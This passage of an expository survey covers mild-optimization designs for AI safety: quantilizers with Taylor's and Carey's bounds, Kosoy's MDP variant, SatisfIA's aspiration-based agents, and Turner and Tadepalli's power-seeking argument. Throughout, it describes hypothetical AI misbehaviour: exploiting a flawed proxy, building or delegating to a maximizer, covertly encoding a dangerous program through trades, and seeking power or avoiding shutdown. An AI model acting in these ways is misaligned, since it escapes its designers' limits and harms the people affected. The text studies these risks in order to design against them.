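2. The base probabilities of the action at the cutoff and all those above it add up to at least q. Divided by q, they add up to at least 1. The actions above the cutoff have already received their full D(a)/q, so the probability left for the action at the cutoff cannot exceed its own D(a)/q. Hence Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
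3. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding over all actions gives

E[C, under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) · E[C, under the base distribution].

The only assumption about C is that it is never negative. The designer does not have to know which actions are harmful or why, so the guarantee also covers harms that nobody has thought of.

In a hypothetical example, a trading agent could raise its score with an exploit that crashes the market. The exploit has a base probability of one in a million, carries a hidden cost of 1,000, and lies in the top 1% of actions by score. No other action has a hidden cost. A maximizer that prefers the exploit takes it every time, at a cost of 1,000. A 1% quantilizer takes it with probability 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001, for an average cost of 0.1. That is 100 times the base distribution's average cost of 0.001, but one ten-thousandth of the maximizer's.

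If the base distribution describes what people do, an agent can't give a dangerous plan a larger share of the top 1% by listing thousands of trivial variants of it, because the variants split the plan's probability among them. The variants could fill the top 1% if every written plan counted equally. The bound holds for any group of actions taken together, so the agent's chance of choosing one of the variants is at most 1/q times the chance that a person would.

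The same reasoning applies to building a maximizer, the plan that gave satisficers trouble. MIRI argues that maximizing can be an effective way to satisfice without being an effective way to quantilize. If people would hand the decision to a maximizer once in a billion cases, a 1% quantilizer will do so at most once in ten million. This argument depends heavily on the base distribution. If it is modelled on software engineers, who write optimizing programs for a living, delegating to such a program is ordinary.

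### Why no other rule guarantees more

A limit on hidden cost would mean little if some other rule had a lower limit and a higher score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines this with a framework called the robust reward problem. The agent's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward U, which it knows, and an implicit reward I, which it does not. It also has demonstrations, whose distribution D serves as the base distribution. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if

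E[I, under D] ≥ −k.

The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but must then show it in the demonstrations. The demonstrators may still make mistakes that the instructions don't mention, as long as these reduce utility by no more than k on average. The agent's goal is to find the strategy with the best guaranteed performance, meaning the highest expected U + I under the worst I that the demonstrations allow.

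In Taylor's original setting, hidden effects can only be bad, so I is never above 0. The bound then guarantees a q-quantilizer a true performance of at least

E[U, under the quantilizer] − k/q.

Carey restates Taylor's optimality theorem in two parts. The first is that no strategy using only actions found in the demonstrations has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with a suitable q. Suppose the largest factor by which the strategy raises any action's probability is 1/q. In the worst case, the entire hidden cost falls on that action and the strategy loses k/q, which is also the most a q-quantilizer could lose. The quantilizer scores at least as well on U, because it gives the best actions as much probability as a limit of 1/q allows.

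The second part covers strategies that sometimes take an action the demonstrators never take. These strategies have no guarantee, because the demonstrations place no limit on how harmful such an action is. This is a problem for a popular compromise between imitation and optimization, in which the agent maximizes a weighted sum of its score and its similarity to the demonstrations. Such an agent usually settles on a single action. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a joint, each action has a base probability of zero, so its hidden harm could be arbitrarily large.

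The theorem does not specify q, and the best value depends on k, as the building example shows. The table gives the guaranteed saving, after the worst possible hidden cost, for several values of k. At a q of 0.05, the quantilizer always shuts down the ventilation.

| Average hidden cost of the engineer's choices (k) | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 (imitation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | €8,000 | €4,250 | €2,900 | €1,950 |
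| €400 | €2,000 | €2,750 | €2,300 | €1,650 |
| €800 | −€6,000 | €750 | €1,500 | €1,250 |
| €1,200 | −€14,000 | −€1,250 | €700 | €850 |

If the engineer's choices do almost no unseen harm, so that k is near zero, the AI can safely choose the highest-scoring action. As k grows, the best q rises, until the AI does best by imitating the engineer. Quantilizing does better than both maximizing and imitation only when some fairly common actions score well above average, because each reduction in q has to raise the score by more than it raises k/q.

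### When hidden effects can also be good

So far we have assumed that demonstrators can do unseen harm but not unseen good. Real people's actions often have benefits that nobody wrote into the instructions. For example, an engineer who seals the windows may also keep out street noise, which the energy bill does not show.

Suppose a hidden benefit can be worth up to c per action. Carey shows that the quantilizer's guarantee then becomes

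E[U, under the quantilizer] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

The last term is needed because the engineer's average may combine large unseen harms with unseen benefits that offset them, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. With q = 0.1 and c = €1,000, this possibility lowers the guarantee by another €9,000. Quantilizing is still the best strategy here, but for large c the best q may well be 1.

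Things change if hidden benefits have no upper limit while hidden harms cannot exceed c. Any quantilizer with q below 1 drops some low-scoring actions. In the worst case, one of these carries an enormous hidden benefit, which makes the demonstrations look fine on average, while everything the quantilizer still does carries the full harm c. Its guarantee is then its average score minus c. A maximizer suffers the same loss of c at worst and has a higher score, so it does better. Imitation guarantees the demonstrators' average score minus k, and the better of these two is the best guarantee available. (Carey's theorem as printed puts every strategy below *both* guarantees, which cannot be right, since the maximizer attains its own. The proof supports the weaker claim, which is all the conclusion needs.)

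If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Suppose two actions are equally common, but one has a hidden harm of a million and the other a hidden benefit of a million. Someone who takes each half the time breaks even. A 0.5-quantilizer takes only the one with the higher score, and if that is the harmful one, it loses a million. Raising both figures makes the loss as large as one likes. The same construction works against every strategy that departs from the demonstrations, because any such strategy must take some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often.

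Much therefore depends on which case describes the world. Taylor worried that most ordinary actions might turn out very good or very bad through distant chains of consequences, and that a superintelligence could predict which. People cannot foresee these effects, so the harms and benefits of their actions roughly cancel, but a quantilizer might multiply the harms without keeping the benefits. MIRI lists this among the proposal's known weaknesses. An AI that runs a society's affairs for decades surely falls under the unlimited case. A narrow task with short-lived effects comes closer to Taylor's assumption, provided the demonstrators were not doing a lot of good that went unnoticed. Carey's experiments in three simulated tasks belong with the evidence from trained models.

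### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee covers a single choice. In the trading example, a 1% quantilizer takes the exploit once in 10,000 decisions on average. Over 10,000 separate decisions, it has a 63% chance of taking the exploit at least once, compared with about 1% for the source. Its expected total cost is still only a hundred times the source's, because the costs of separate exploits add up.

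Harms that depend on a *combination* of choices are a bigger problem when the agent quantilizes each choice separately. Suppose an agent plays two games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 12.5%. An agent that quantilizes each game separately picks two numbers that are each at least 0.875. An agent that quantilizes the pair picks any two numbers that add up to at least 1.5. Suppose also that harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875. Choosing from the base distribution causes harm once in 64 attempts on average. The agent that quantilizes the pair causes it eight times as often, which is the most the bound allows. The agent that quantilizes each game separately causes it every time, or 64 times as often. With n separate decisions, the factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ.

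Taylor illustrated how bad this can get with an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. An AI that chooses its trades to shape that program could write the code of a dangerous AI, even if it makes no single trade more than twice as likely as the coin does. If harm were additive, meaning that the total was the sum of the harms of individual trades, the AI would be at most twice as harmful as the coin. But almost all the harm here comes from the pattern of trades. Taylor did not think that agents quantilizing step by step would normally do this, but the example shows that assuming additivity is dangerous.

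The agent could instead quantilize once, over complete policies that specify what it will do in every situation. The factor of 1/q then applies to the whole run. But picking from the best 1% of policies gives the agent only about as much influence over the whole run as seven yes-or-no choices, since log₂(100) is about 6.6. An agent that picked from the better half of its actions at each of 1,000 steps would in effect make 1,000 such choices.

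In 2018 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed an intermediate solution for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state s has a known reward R(s). Kosoy adds an unknown, nonnegative penalty to each state and assumes that a trusted reference policy σ incurs an average penalty of at most 1. The agent looks for the policy π with the best worst case.

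Let Z_π(s) be the share of its time that policy π spends in state s, usually with early steps counting for more than late ones. In the worst case the whole penalty falls on the state whose share has grown by the largest factor. The agent therefore maximizes

E[R, under Z_π] − η · maxₛ Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

where η is the weight on hidden penalties. If the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 2%, the factor for that state is 20. A policy that enters a state the reference policy never reaches has no guarantee, just like a strategy that uses an action nobody demonstrated.

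This limits how often the agent reaches unusual states, however unusual the actions that lead there. Kosoy proved that when the weight on later steps falls by a constant factor at each step, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. A computer can find one in time polynomial in the size of the problem, as with ordinary optimization. The policy may have to randomize, which is never necessary in ordinary optimization.

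The method still assumes that harm depends on the states in the model. If the state includes the file that the other computer is writing, the penalty can apply to files that contain dangerous programs, and the agent will avoid making those files much more likely. Leaving the file out of the model removes this protection. But a million-bit file has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so even an algorithm that is efficient in the number of states can't handle a complete model. The designer therefore has to know in advance which features of the world matter, which Taylor's single-choice bound did not require.

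### Finding a source worth trusting

A quantilizer can multiply the risk in its source. If the source has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, a 1% quantilizer could have a one-in-ten chance. The source therefore needs to be very safe but also varied enough for its best actions to be useful.

The base distribution is usually modeled on what people do. But a very accurate model of a person might predict the person's action with near certainty. The top 1% of such a distribution is almost the same as the whole, so the quantilizer just imitates the person. One reply is that people miss many good actions because they don't think of them, not because they consider and reject them. The base distribution could therefore include what a person might have done after starting from different first thoughts. The distribution would then depend partly on the designer's choices, and somebody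 would have to judge whether the added actions are as safe as those the person would actually take.

The base distribution can also change once people know how it will be used. A school is quantilizing if it ranks applicants by their former pupils' test scores and hires at random from the top tenth. Its choice is reasonably safe if the applicants taught those pupils without thinking of the ranking. Once teachers know that scores decide who gets hired, more of them will teach to the test. The hidden harm will then rise throughout the base distribution, and no choice of q prevents this.

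This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms. Quantilizers address "extremal" Goodhart, where a proxy that fits ordinary cases fails at the extremes. Under "adversarial" Goodhart, other agents manipulate the proxy, as the teachers do. *Embedded Agency* adds that a rich enough space of options will contain some that act like adversaries, and it warns against assuming that a remedy for some forms works for all of them.

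### Mediocre plans and missed discoveries

A quantilizer limits rare harms to at most 1/q times their base probability, and it limits rare successes in the same way. If one human research plan in a billion would cure a disease, a 1% quantilizer finds a cure at most once in ten million attempts. Lowering q raises the odds of both a cure and a disaster. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks in which an unusually good human performance is enough. Taylor left open whether such a conservative agent could do anything decisive, such as shutting down a dangerous AI. Her paper proposes one more ambitious approach, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization, where the designer requires low impact only within a restricted domain.

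In 2017, Stuart Armstrong examined how quantilizers can fail even when the proxy is sound for ordinary actions. In the favourable case, most actions in the top fraction q score well and cause little hidden harm, and only a thin tail at the top is disastrous. If q is too high, the agent chooses among many mediocre actions and achieves little, and if it is too low, only the disastrous tail remains. If every high score comes with great harm, no q will help, because the proxy is bad.

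Armstrong also considered an agent that chooses among all actions whose score is within, for example, 10% of the maximum. This rule excludes mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only harmful, extreme ones. In the building example, the agent would shut down the ventilation every time, because no other action saves more than €9,000. Taylor's guarantee also no longer holds, since actions near the maximum may make up an arbitrarily small fraction of the base distribution.

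His remedy was to change the task. Suppose an AI should make one paperclip, and its utility is capped at one. The designers leave some steel, simple tools for melting and stretching it, and a pair of robot arms within reach. People can see that a safe and effective plan exists, and there are probably many similar ones. The top of the ranking then contains plenty of harmless plans, so choosing at random from the top should usually go well. In this setting Armstrong preferred the version that stays near the maximum, because the designers know the maximum from the cap. This probably works for paperclips, but it relies on people being able to find a safe plan themselves, so it is less useful for problems they give to an AI because they can't find one.

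Some readers of Taylor's proposal have asked why the agent doesn't skip the highest-scoring actions, if that is where proxies fail, and choose from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead. Her theorem assumes only that the average hidden cost is limited, so in the worst case the cost could fall at the 90th percentile as easily as at the 99.9th. Skipping the top would therefore lower the expected score without improving the guarantee. But if a designer knows that the proxy's errors grow quickly with the score, cutting off the top can be the best policy.

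A more dismissive critic argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is just a perfect optimizer with a very short output. In a numbered list of strategies drawn at random, about one in a thousand should be in the top thousandth, and writing down its number takes only about ten bits. So an optimizer limited to about ten bits, plus a constant for describing the list, can score as well as a 0.001-quantilizer. AI safety researchers had already considered limiting an AI's output as a way to control it and found it unsatisfactory. But the two match only in score. The optimizer picks the same strategy every time, and that strategy could carry all the hidden harm, whereas the quantilizer spreads its choice over the whole top fraction. The argument also works best when strategies can be arbitrary computer programs, and a base distribution of human actions is meant to make most of those improbable.

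### Deciding how hard to optimize

In principle, a designer can use the bound to set q. If the source's average hidden cost is c and the designer will accept at most r, then q = c/r keeps the agent within the limit. In the trading example c was 0.001, so a designer willing to accept 0.1 would choose q = 1%. *Embedded Agency* points out that both numbers are hard to obtain, because the designer has to estimate errors that are by definition hidden and needs a way to decide how much risk is acceptable.

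Under stronger assumptions, part of the answer can come from how often the proxy is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that can stay in any state it likes but sees false rewards in some of them. The agent first looks at all the states, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ. If a fraction f of the states is corrupt, the best setting is

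δ = 1 − √f.

If 1% of states are corrupt, the agent should accept any state with an observed reward of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the fraction of corrupt states, f, approaches zero, so does the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward. The designer must still know roughly what f is.

Correlation is a more familiar measure of a proxy's quality, and it turns out to justify surprisingly little selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a proxy whose correlation with the real goal is ρ and suggests that choosing from a smaller top fraction than

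α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

can be counterproductive. For ρ = 0.9, α is just under one half. By the same formula a 1% quantilizer would need a correlation of about 0.99995, and a correlation below 0.71 would justify no selection at all. The warning applies when the proxy's errors have thick tails, meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare. If the errors follow a normal distribution, heavy selection does much less damage. So a designer has to know how the largest errors behave, and a high average correlation reveals little about that.

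Jeremy Gillen proposed in 2023 that the agent's own uncertainty should determine how much it optimizes. His agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions instead of a single proxy. It could learn this distribution from people's ratings of how well attempts at a task went, for example. The agent also has a generalization bound, an upper limit on the distribution's average error on ordinary policies that were not in the training data. Developers can estimate this limit by testing the model on data held back from training.

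Gillen measures error by surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability density that the agent assigned to a policy's true value. Let B be the limit on average surprise under the base distribution, and let m be a constant large enough that surprise plus m is never negative. Taylor's argument then applies with surprise in place of harm:

average surprise under the agent's own choices + m ≤ (B + m)/q.

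Here 1/q is the largest factor by which the agent raises any policy's probability. The agent considers every utility function consistent with this inequality and chooses the mix of policies with the best worst-case result. Better knowledge of what people want lowers B and lets the agent optimize harder. In unfamiliar situations, where its estimates are poor, the agent stays closer to the base distribution. The result is often an ordinary quantilizer, but in some of Gillen's examples the agent also avoids the highest-scoring policies because their estimated values are too uncertain. For long plans, he suggests drawing each step conditional on the steps before it, so that the limit applies to the whole plan. In theory this solves the problem of repeated choices, but it requires a model that can estimate how unusual an entire plan is.

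This is the best answer so far to the complaint that q is arbitrary, because it replaces a guess about acceptable risk with a quantity that developers can try to measure. The performance lost in practice depends on how tight the bounds are. Gillen cites an error bound of about 16% for a handwritten-digit classifier whose true error is estimated at 1.8%. If the AI in the building example overstated a k of €100 by the same factor of about nine, its best choice would move from q = 0.05 to q = 0.5, and its average saving would fall from €10,000 to €3,100. The measurement also comes from ordinary policies, so it cannot show that the base distribution was safe.

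One commenter replied that nearly every way of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some worst case, so a proof of optimality means little unless someone also shows that this worst case is the one to worry about. Carey's cases show that this objection applies to Taylor's theorem too. Gillen concedes two further weaknesses. The first is that a quantilizer may still build or become a maximizer, which he would discourage by penalizing policies that gain much more power than expected. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilization among the decision rules it analyses, so the concern about power is not limited to maximizers. The second is that developers will always have a commercial temptation to let the agent optimize slightly harder than the bound allows, because lowering q never reduces the expected score and usually raises it, while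 each small step adds only a little hidden risk.

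## Agents that aim for a target value instead of a maximum

A quantilizer still treats a higher score as better, and its designer only limits how strongly it optimizes for one. Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, wants to drop the assumption that more is better. He and his collaborators in the SatisfIA project design agents that try to bring some quantity to a given value or into a given range. They call these agents aspiration-based and describe them in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024), a series of online posts.

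### Dropping "more is better"

Heitzig claims that nobody can define human welfare precisely enough for a powerful agent to maximize it safely. Welfare theorists have tried for centuries and still disagree. He concludes that no powerful agent should maximize any function of the state of the world.

The designers instead give the agent an evaluation metric, a quantity that matters for the task, such as the global mean temperature, a client's body weight or the number of apples in the kitchen. Nobody wants these to grow without limit. The agent's task is to make the expected total equal to a target, for example 21 apples.

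A satisficer that aims for at least 21 apples could strip an orchard bare, since any number above 21 is also acceptable. An aspiration-based agent aims for 21 apples on average, so stripping the orchard would overshoot its target.

An upper limit also helps against a faulty proxy. In the earlier example of 10,000 plans, only the ten disastrous ones scored above 80, so an agent that accepts only scores between 60 and 80 can't choose any of them. This works when the proxy's errors push the scores of bad plans above the limit, but a disastrous plan that scored 70 would still be accepted.

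The behaviour of such an agent maximizes a function that equals 1 when it hits the target and 0 otherwise, so one could call the agent a maximizer. Heitzig considers this trivial, because for any program, one can construct a function afterwards that its behaviour maximizes. He cares about whether the agent chooses its actions by searching for a maximum. This matters in practice, because an agent that searched for the maximum of the 1-or-0 function would behave like the AI that buys cameras to check its pink car.

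### How the agent hits its target

Suppose an agent can take an action worth 2 or an action worth 10, and its target is 5. It should take the second with probability

p = (5 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.375,

because 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 2 = 5.

The agent could use the same formula to choose at random between two complete plans, one that maximizes the total and one that minimizes it. It would hit any reachable target on average, but its behaviour would be terrible. If people asked it to restore the pre-industrial climate, it might cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the expected temperature matched the target.

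The SatisfIA algorithm therefore decides step by step and tries to use intermediate actions. It needs a world model that gives the probability of each next state. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Working backwards from the end of the task, compute the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent can still reach from each state, and after each action.
2. In the current state, give each action its own target. If the current target lies within the action's range, use it unchanged. Otherwise use the nearest end of the range.
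3. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current target and one whose target is at or above it.
4. Choose between these two at random, with the probability that makes their average equal the current target.
5. Act and observe the new state. If the action's target was, for example, a quarter of the way up the action's range, set the new target a quarter of the way up the new state's range.

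The project illustrates this with a household robot that shops for apples. The robot can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus there. Walking always gets it there before closing time, while the bus does so two times out of three. At the market it buys either three or six apples. Its target is 2.5 apples, which makes sense as an average over many weeks.

| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | The action's target |
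|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot picks staying and walking as its two candidates, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples. If it picks the bus, it doesn't need to randomize yet, because 2.5 is within the bus's range. The target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so when the robot reaches the market, it aims for 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. It buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. If the bus is late, the target drops to 0. The bus is on time with probability 2/3, so the robot buys an average of 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples.

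The algorithm hits any reachable target on average if the world model is correct and the agent never returns to an earlier state. The proof works backward to the starting state, showing that if the agent hits its target on average from every later state, it also does so from the current one. Step 5 keeps the target at the same relative height in the range, so the gain from the current step plus the average new target equals the action's target. Step 4 makes the average of the two action targets equal the current target. The guarantee doesn't cover targets outside the initial range.

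An agent that simply subtracts its gains from its target will average too much if luck can carry it past the target. Suppose the target is 10 and the first step yields either 15, after which the task ends, or 1, with equal chances. After a 1, the agent will aim for 9 more, so it ends with 15 or 10 and averages 12.5. To average 10, it would have to aim for only 4 more after a 1 and end with 5. That is reasonable if the task repeats, as when a household shops every week, because the high and low results average out. If the task happens only once, the agent settles for 5 when 10 was available, to balance a 15 it did not get.

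Step 2 has a weakness too. If an action's target is at the end of its range, the agent behaves exactly like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. For example, the robot that walks with a target of 3 has to buy as few apples as possible. Designers can avoid this by computing the ranges from two more moderate policies instead of the maximizing and minimizing ones, though the agent can then reach fewer targets.

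### Choosing among adequate plans

Usually only one policy, or a few similar ones, will maximize a score, while very many will hit a target. Heitzig explains in *Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals* (April 2024) that if the possible policies form a space of d dimensions, those whose average score exactly equals the target typically form a set of d − 1 dimensions. Allowing a range of averages brings the set back to d dimensions. Step 3 doesn't specify which two actions the agent picks, so designers can make it prefer safer ones.

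The project's first criteria for preventing extreme actions were deliberately simple, and they failed because they take only the next step into account. Suppose an agent has a week to bring home 14 apples, and can harvest or eat up to six a day. If it follows the criterion of keeping its target near the middle of what it can still reach, it harvests six apples, then six, then two, and does nothing for the rest of the week. If it follows the criterion of keeping each day's change small, it does nothing for four days, then harvests two, six and six. If the designers add the two criteria together, the agent still harvests six on the first day.

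Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, propose criteria that look further. The agent can prefer plans whose total varies little, or plans close to a default policy learned from people who do similar tasks. It can also avoid states with a high "disordering potential". This measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it broke down in the worst possible way. For a state s it is

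H(s) = log Σₐ exp(H(s, a)),

where H(s, a) is the greatest unpredictability the agent could cause after taking action a, including the randomness of the action's own result. In a world without chance, where every action leads somewhere different, H(s) is the logarithm of the number of courses of events the agent could bring about. A robot with access only to a kitchen has a lower disordering potential than one with access to a power station.

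Heitzig warns against having an agent minimize even a good combination of such criteria, because the designers will probably have forgotten something and the agent would exploit the omission. He suggests that the agent choose each action with probability proportional to exp(−β·L), where L is the action's combined penalty and β sets how strongly the penalty counts. Suppose disordering potential is the only criterion, and one action leaves 4 possible courses of events while another leaves 400. With β = 1, the agent takes the first action 100 times as often as the second, and with β = 0.5 only 10 times as often.

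Dima and colleagues, like Taylor, expect randomness to add some safety, since a random adequate action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. This argument again depends on harmful actions being rare among adequate ones, though Heitzig doubts that the known theorems on power-seeking apply to agents that do not choose uniformly among adequate plans.

### Several quantities at once

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. Someone may want ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mix, at no more than €1 each. The designer of a maximizer has to combine fruit and money into a single score. Dima and colleagues instead let the designer specify a region of acceptable totals, and the agent's expected totals must fall inside it. The quantities can also be probabilities. For example, the designer can require at least a 90% chance of delivering a parcel and at most a 1% chance of damaging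 anything.

The reachable totals form an interval when there is one quantity and a polygon, which may have many corners, when there are two. The algorithm replaces the polygon with a triangle whose corners are the results of three reference policies. For d quantities, it uses d + 1 such policies. In each state, the agent picks one action freely, by its safety criteria, and one more for each corner to correct the average if necessary. It then gives the freely chosen action the highest probability that keeps the expected totals inside the region.

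The preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, which makes the method practical for moderately large models. The agent's search for suitable reference policies has no proven time limit, but in simulations it took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average, where d is the number of quantities. The simulations covered one to eight quantities, with 1,000 random environments for each value of d.

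The paper also shows that an agent that starts as a satisficer can stop being one. Suppose an action's possible totals range from 0 to 10, and the agent will accept anything from 8 to the maximum of 10. The action is equally likely to lead to a poor state, where the agent can get 0 to 4, or a rich one, where it can get 0 to 16. The algorithm shifts the target range to match each state and shrinks it where it does not fit, which gives 3.2 to 4 in the poor state and 13.4 to 15.4 in the rich one. In the rich state, the agent will refuse the maximum of 16, which a satisficer would accept.

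### When the agent has to learn the values

The planning algorithm relies on an accurate world model, but many agents have to learn by trial and error instead. In SatisfIA's first experiments, an intern of Heitzig's spent two months testing aspiration-based agents that learn this way. The agents used an adapted form of Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates the total future reward of each action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Some versions used a neural network to make the estimates.

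In one design, the agent aimed at every step for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the worst action's value to the best's, so λ = 1 made it a maximizer and λ = 0 a minimizer. When the agent repeatedly chose among slot-machine arms with noisy rewards, its average total reward rose in proportion to λ. In a small boat-racing game, the total seemed to rise with λ², and results from an empty grid with an exit looked similar but noisier.

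The total may not be proportional to λ because early choices affect which rewards are available later. Suppose the agent reaches a profitable state with probability λ, earns 20λ there on average, and earns nothing elsewhere. Its average total is 20λ², so λ = 0.5 yields 5, while λ = 1 yields 20. A designer who wants a particular total therefore can't simply set λ in proportion to it.

The intern therefore gave the next design a target total, which the agent adjusted from state to state much as the planning algorithm does. Training was unstable. In the slot-machine task, the agent at first chose the best arms regardless of its target, and overshot. Later in training, it learned to avoid rewards towards the end of each episode, which brought its average back down.

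This happened because the agent's early estimates were too low. Suppose it estimates that the two actions worth 2 and 10 are worth 1 and 5. With a target of 5, it will take the better action every time and earn 10. A maximizer with the same estimates makes no mistake, because it only needs to rank the actions correctly. An aspiration-based agent needs the actual values, and if it underestimates them badly enough, it behaves like the maximizer its designers wanted to avoid.

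Subtracting rewards from the target worked better here than the theoretically sound adjustment, since an agent that had collected too much could often stop collecting. Another design learned its upper and lower estimates separately. After 100,000 training steps, both estimates were still too low in the boat race and the slot-machine task, although the agents' behaviour had settled. After a million steps, the theoretically sound adjustment did as well as subtraction in both tasks. The design still did poorly in the empty grid. The intern suspected, but did not test, that one estimate came mostly from an agent lingering in a corner and the other from an agent heading for the exit, so each was based on states that were rare in the other's data.

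The project then turned to planning with a given world model, partly to separate the problems of learning from those of the decision rule. Dima and colleagues report that later preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest learning can work after all. But agents still need accurate values, and accuracy matters most in unfamiliar situations, where estimates are usually worst.

### Whether an upper bound makes the agent stable

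Armstrong's *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* examines whether an upper bound stops a satisficer from turning itself into a maximizer. His "doubly bounded satisficer" must keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper bound.

In one of his cases, the agent will see two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and choose one as its utility. Choosing at random gives an expected utility of 1/2, and always taking the higher number gives 2/3. If the bounds are just below and just above 1/2, the agent can choose at random but cannot become a maximizer of U, because its expected utility would then exceed the upper bound. If they are just below and just above 2/3, it has to maximize U or come very close. The upper bound therefore prevents the agent from becoming a maximizer only when the bound is clearly below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve.

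Even then the agent isn't reflectively stable, because it will accept any successor that keeps U within the bounds. It could build a machine that maximizes something unrelated, as long as U still averages 1/2. If the agent faces no uncertainty, it could also become a maximizer of a different function that equals 1 when U is within the bounds and 0 otherwise. Armstrong claims only that his agent does not become a maximizer "directly", and he doesn't think the design is useful in itself. The SatisfIA researchers acknowledge that their agents might cause others to maximize, but leave that problem outside the project for now.

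Armstrong adds that an agent with two bounds may prefer ignorance if it cannot modify itself. Suppose it needs an expected utility of about 1/2 and must choose between two randomly drawn numbers. Choosing blindly is acceptable, but if it sees that the numbers are 0.8 and 0.9, neither is acceptable. SatisfIA's moving target removes this problem. Before the agent sees the numbers, it aims for 1/2, halfway between the worst and best expected results, 1/3 and 2/3. After seeing them, it aims halfway between 0.8 and 0.9 and picks one by coin toss. Over many pairs of numbers, its average is still 1/2.

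### How much control a target demands

Hitting an exact value can take more control over the world than exceeding it. An agent that must end up with exactly 21 apples has a reason to recount them, guard the bowl and stop anyone from eating one. If the target is a precise global temperature, the agent might seek control over every volcano and power station. An aspiration-based agent could then be as dangerous as a maximizer.

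In SatisfIA's basic approach, the target applies to the *expected* total. The agent doesn't have to guard the bowl, because predictable losses are already in the average and unpredictable gains and losses cancel out. But limiting only the average permits far too much, as the choice between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect shows. It also weakens the protection that an upper limit gave in the example of the 10,000 plans. An agent whose expected score must lie between 60 and 80 can choose, with probability 0.6, a disastrous plan that scores 100 and otherwise a poor plan that scores 20, for an average of 68.

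Designers therefore have to limit how much the total varies, which again gives the agent a reason to seek control. Heitzig agrees that this is a danger, and notes that even achieving an exact average requires unusually precise policies. He recommends that the agent aim for a range instead of a single value, and mildly prefer low variance rather than minimize it. He also recommends setting the required probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent does not maximize that probability instead.

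How much this helps depends on whether the probability has an upper limit. Suppose the AI that paints the car must succeed with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95. A plan with cameras and backup cameras that succeeds 99.99% of the time is too reliable to use every time. If the range runs from 0.90 to 1, as in Dima and colleagues' example of desirable events, that plan is acceptable. An upper limit of 0.95 also requires the AI to fail at least 5% of the time, which few customers want. The agent can still get around the limit by carrying out the camera plan with probability 0.93 and doing nothing otherwise. The target therefore permits a modest plan but doesn't make the agent choose one, so designers have to rely on the safety criteria for that.

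## Whether agents with limited goals still seek power

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli argue that an agent can tend to seek power without maximizing anything, provided that changing its goal readily changes what it does. Their argument challenges the idea behind satisficers, quantilizers and aspiration-based agents, which is that an agent becomes dangerous by pursuing its goal too hard.

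Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives an agent more power, and being shut down takes all of it away. Philosophers call something that helps with most final goals a convergent instrumental goal. Staying switched on is the standard example, since an agent that is off can neither fetch coffee nor make paperclips. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and others, 2019) proved a version of the claim that agents tend to seek power, but only for agents that choose optimally. This left open the possibility that an agent that settles for less would behave differently.

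### How a change of goal changes the choice

Turner and Tadepalli begin with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the character goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer chooses death only if death has a utility of 10. For each such goal, swapping the utility of death with that of the cherry or the apple gives two goals under which the agent survives. So twice as many of these goals favour survival as death.

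The argument works for any agent whose choice moves when the utilities move. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X when its adjustable setting is θ. The setting is usually a utility function, but it can be anything the designers can change. Let A be the outcomes the agent can reach without keeping its options open, and B those it can reach only by keeping them open. The agent's decision rule is retargetable from A to B if some fixed rearrangement φ has this effect on every setting θ:

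if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

Whenever the agent favours A, the same swap makes it favour B. Suppose there are n such rearrangements and they always produce different settings. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, among all the rearranged versions of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. This follows because each setting that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two settings share a partner.

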